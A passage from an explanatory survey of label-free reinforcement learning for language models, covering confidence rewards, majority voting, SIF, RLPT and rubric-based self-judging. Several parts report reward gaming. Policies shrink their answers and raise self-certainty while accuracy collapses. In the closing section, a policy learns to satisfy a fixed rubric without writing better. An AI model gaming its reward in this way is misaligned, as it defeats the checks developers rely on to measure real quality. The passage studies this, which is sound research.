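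Averaging does not always reduce the shortening, although He and colleagues expected it to. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four confidence rewards on programming problems, all averaged over tokens. Answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while a run that used real test programs kept them at about 5,300. The best confidence reward reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30 and then declined. Its peak was slightly above the 15.4% that the run with tests reached by step 100. Self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Two of the researchers behind Intuitor took part in this study.

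The early gains may also overstate how much the models' reasoning improves. In *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), most models trained with confidence rewards improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below their starting level. The improvement came mainly from following the required answer format and only slightly from better reasoning. As training went on, the models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders a step.

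Models that had already been instruction-tuned gained little or got worse, which matters because most teams start from such a model. However, the study did not cover majority voting, and Zuo and colleagues reported gains from voting for instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models.

### Wrong votes can cancel

The sharpening proof treats each problem separately, but a training step averages over many problems and changes parameters that they all share. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this averaging explains why voting works as well as it does. In their measurements, a problem's own label caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem, and the other problems in the batch caused the rest. If the wrong votes push the shared parameters in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, while those of the correct votes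 reinforce each other.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained for 20 steps with majority votes as the reward, then tested on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, which were almost entirely absent from the training data. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling the unchanged model would have produced by chance. Sharpening the model's answer to each problem separately could not have produced this gain. He et al. saw a similar effect when they trained copies of a model on six problems for which its preferred answers were mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right.

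The effect of labelling errors therefore depends on whether they have something in common. Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of each training update with the direction that correct labels would give, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The score stayed at about 1 when they reversed 20% of the correct labels at random, but fell to 0.29 when they reversed the same share by a rule based on answer length. Confidence rewards did somewhat worse than voting because they favour the same style of answer on every problem.

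Training on correct labels still gave better results than training on majority votes. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a single answer rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct labels. But the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with correct labels. Training on votes therefore mostly made single answers as accurate as the starting model's majority answer already was, which is close to what the sharpening account predicts. The runs were far too short to test whether the eventual collapse can be avoided.

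This method would work badly for questions about renting. If a model has learned the wrong notice period for one country, it will repeat the mistake in its answers to every question about that country, and the wrong answer will get the most votes.

### Small test sets and selective feedback

Intrinsic rewards are less likely to cause collapse when the set of training questions is small. He et al. ran 600 training steps on random subsets of DAPO-17k. Training on 32 or 128 problems never led to collapse, but training on 512 or more did. The policy moved about half as far from the starting model with 32 problems as with 512, which suggests that it adjusted to those few questions without changing much elsewhere. Training on the 40 questions of a 2023 mathematics competition raised accuracy on them and on AIME 2024.

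When the team trained the model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong, its accuracy on other problems still improved, which makes the reason for such gains less clear. The model can't have learned correct answers from those labels, so the gain may resemble those from random rewards, where training strengthened a useful habit.

On larger datasets, a developer would have to stop training before the decline begins. The intrinsic reward keeps rising, so it can't be used to tell when that is. Very short or repetitive answers are a warning sign, but the dependable method is to test the model regularly on a few hundred problems with known answers. This test set is a source of feedback, though it is much smaller than a training set.

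He and colleagues also found that the collapse can help predict how much a model will gain from later training with correct answers. They recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of a model's voting rewards were correct, and models that took longer to reach it gained more. Running this test on seven models took less than a fifth as many tokens as training them all with correct answers. The test still needs correct answers to check the rewards, although the paper describes it as needing none.

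Several groups have tried to build better intrinsic rewards. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) compares the reasoning and confidence behind each response as well as its final answer, so a correct minority can sometimes outweigh a wrong majority. The two-stage vote in *Dual Consensus* (2026) brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 79.2% on MATH-500, compared with 78.3% for TTRL.

In October 2026, Lu, Yang and colleagues published the most direct reply to the collapse results, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. When they trained two models with Intuitor, validation accuracy fell to zero while self-certainty kept rising. They suspected that averaging self-certainty over a response can hide uncertainty at the one place that matters.

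The SIF method sorts the self-certainty scores of a response's tokens from highest to lowest and averages them within several windows along that ranking. One response beats another if it scores higher in enough of the windows. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the other responses to the same question. SIF excludes responses below a minimum length, which removes the incentive to be very brief.

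| Average on 12 tests | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Intuitor, best checkpoint | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| TTRL, best checkpoint | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| SIF, last checkpoint | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Correct answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

SIF was more stable than Intuitor. It did better at the end of its run than Intuitor did at its best checkpoint, which had to be chosen using a validation set with known answers. SIF also beat training with correct answers, but only on the two Qwen models. On Llama it gained 1.5 points, less than plain voting did. As with TTRL, the Llama result is the safer guide to what a new model would gain. SIF still measures only the model's confidence, so it can't detect when a confident answer is wrong.

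### The next passage as an answer key

Ordinary text can supply a reward from outside the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, describe a method from the Chinese company Tencent called RLPT. Software splits web pages, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers into sentences and hides one of them. The policy reasons about what the missing sentence might be and then writes a prediction. In half of the exercise it sees only the text before the gap, and in the other half it also sees the sentence after it. A second language model compares the prediction with the real text:

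r = 1 if the prediction means the same as the real passage, and 0 otherwise.

The comparing model is given the real sentence, so it doesn't need to work out what a good one would be. Requiring a match with exactly one sentence proved too strict in early trials, so the final version accepts a prediction that matches the beginning of the next few sentences.

Before this training, the base models needed some SFT so that they could follow the instructions. The table shows what RLPT added for Qwen3-4B-Base.

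| Test | After SFT | After RLPT |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 59.7 | 64.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.3 | 39.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.6 | 27.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.9 | 27.2 |

The RLPT model was also a better starting point for RLVR than the SFT model. After training with checkable answers, the RLPT model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 and the SFT model scored 27.6%. Part of the mathematical gain may come from the data, because the corpus included selected questions with answers as well as raw text.

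He and colleagues describe related methods. One rewards the model for predicting the next token correctly. Another rewards a piece of reasoning according to how much it helps the model predict what comes next.

Text counts as outside information because somebody wrote it before training began, and it doesn't change with the model's outputs. Suppose a guide for tenants states that landlords must give two months' notice, but the policy generates "one month" in four samples out of five. The reward taken from the model's own outputs then favours "one month", while the reward taken from the text favours "two months".

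| Prediction | Advantage from a majority vote | Advantage from the guide's text |
|---|---|---|
| One month (four samples) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Two months (one sample) | −2.0 | +2.0 |

Votes and confidence scores are calculated from the model's own outputs, so they can't correct a mistake that dominates those outputs. The guide can correct such a mistake if the guide is right and at least one sample predicts its contents.

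Text is an imperfect source of correct answers, though. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) points out that a passage can continue in many valid ways, unlike a maths problem with one answer. After the sentence about notice, the guide might explain how to object, or what happens if the landlord gives too little warning. A model that predicts the second when the author chose the first earns 0, even though its prediction was sensible.

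### Open-ended replies

Preference datasets mostly exist for questions without a single correct answer, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use consists of open-ended writing, such as advice, explanations and stories. Majority voting doesn't work for this kind of writing, because sixty-four replies to the landlord question would be 64 different texts, with no most common one to pick. Jin and colleagues note that even computer programs are hard to vote on, because two correct ones can look quite different. A developer could group the replies by their main advice, but the largest group would only show what the model writes most often. That might just be a recommendation to see a lawyer, even if a tenant would find other advice more useful.

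The next passage of a text doesn't show what readers prefer either, because it is only what one author wrote. Training on forum threads would teach the policy to predict forum replies, whether or not readers preferred them.

A confidence score can rank any two texts, but it tends to favour predictable ones. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) corrected this bias towards trivial text in open-ended writing. They rewarded text according to how much more likely it was under a specialist model than under a general one, with a further correction that depended on the probability itself. This improved scores on several writing tests.

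Other methods have the model produce its own comparisons. In *G-Zero* (2026), one copy of a model writes a question and a hint, and a second copy answers with and without the hint. After some filtering, DPO treats the answer written with the hint as the preferred answer. This creates preference pairs without a labeler, but it assumes that the hint helped.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* has the model judge its own short stories and health advice, on the premise that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. The earlier experiment with a judge identical to the policy supports this idea. A fixed rubric soon failed because the policy learned to satisfy it without writing better, so the method keeps adding new criteria and gives them extra weight. Because the criteria still come from the model, the rubric may reward sentimental endings if the model favours them, and the developer would need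 to have readers compare the stories to detect this.
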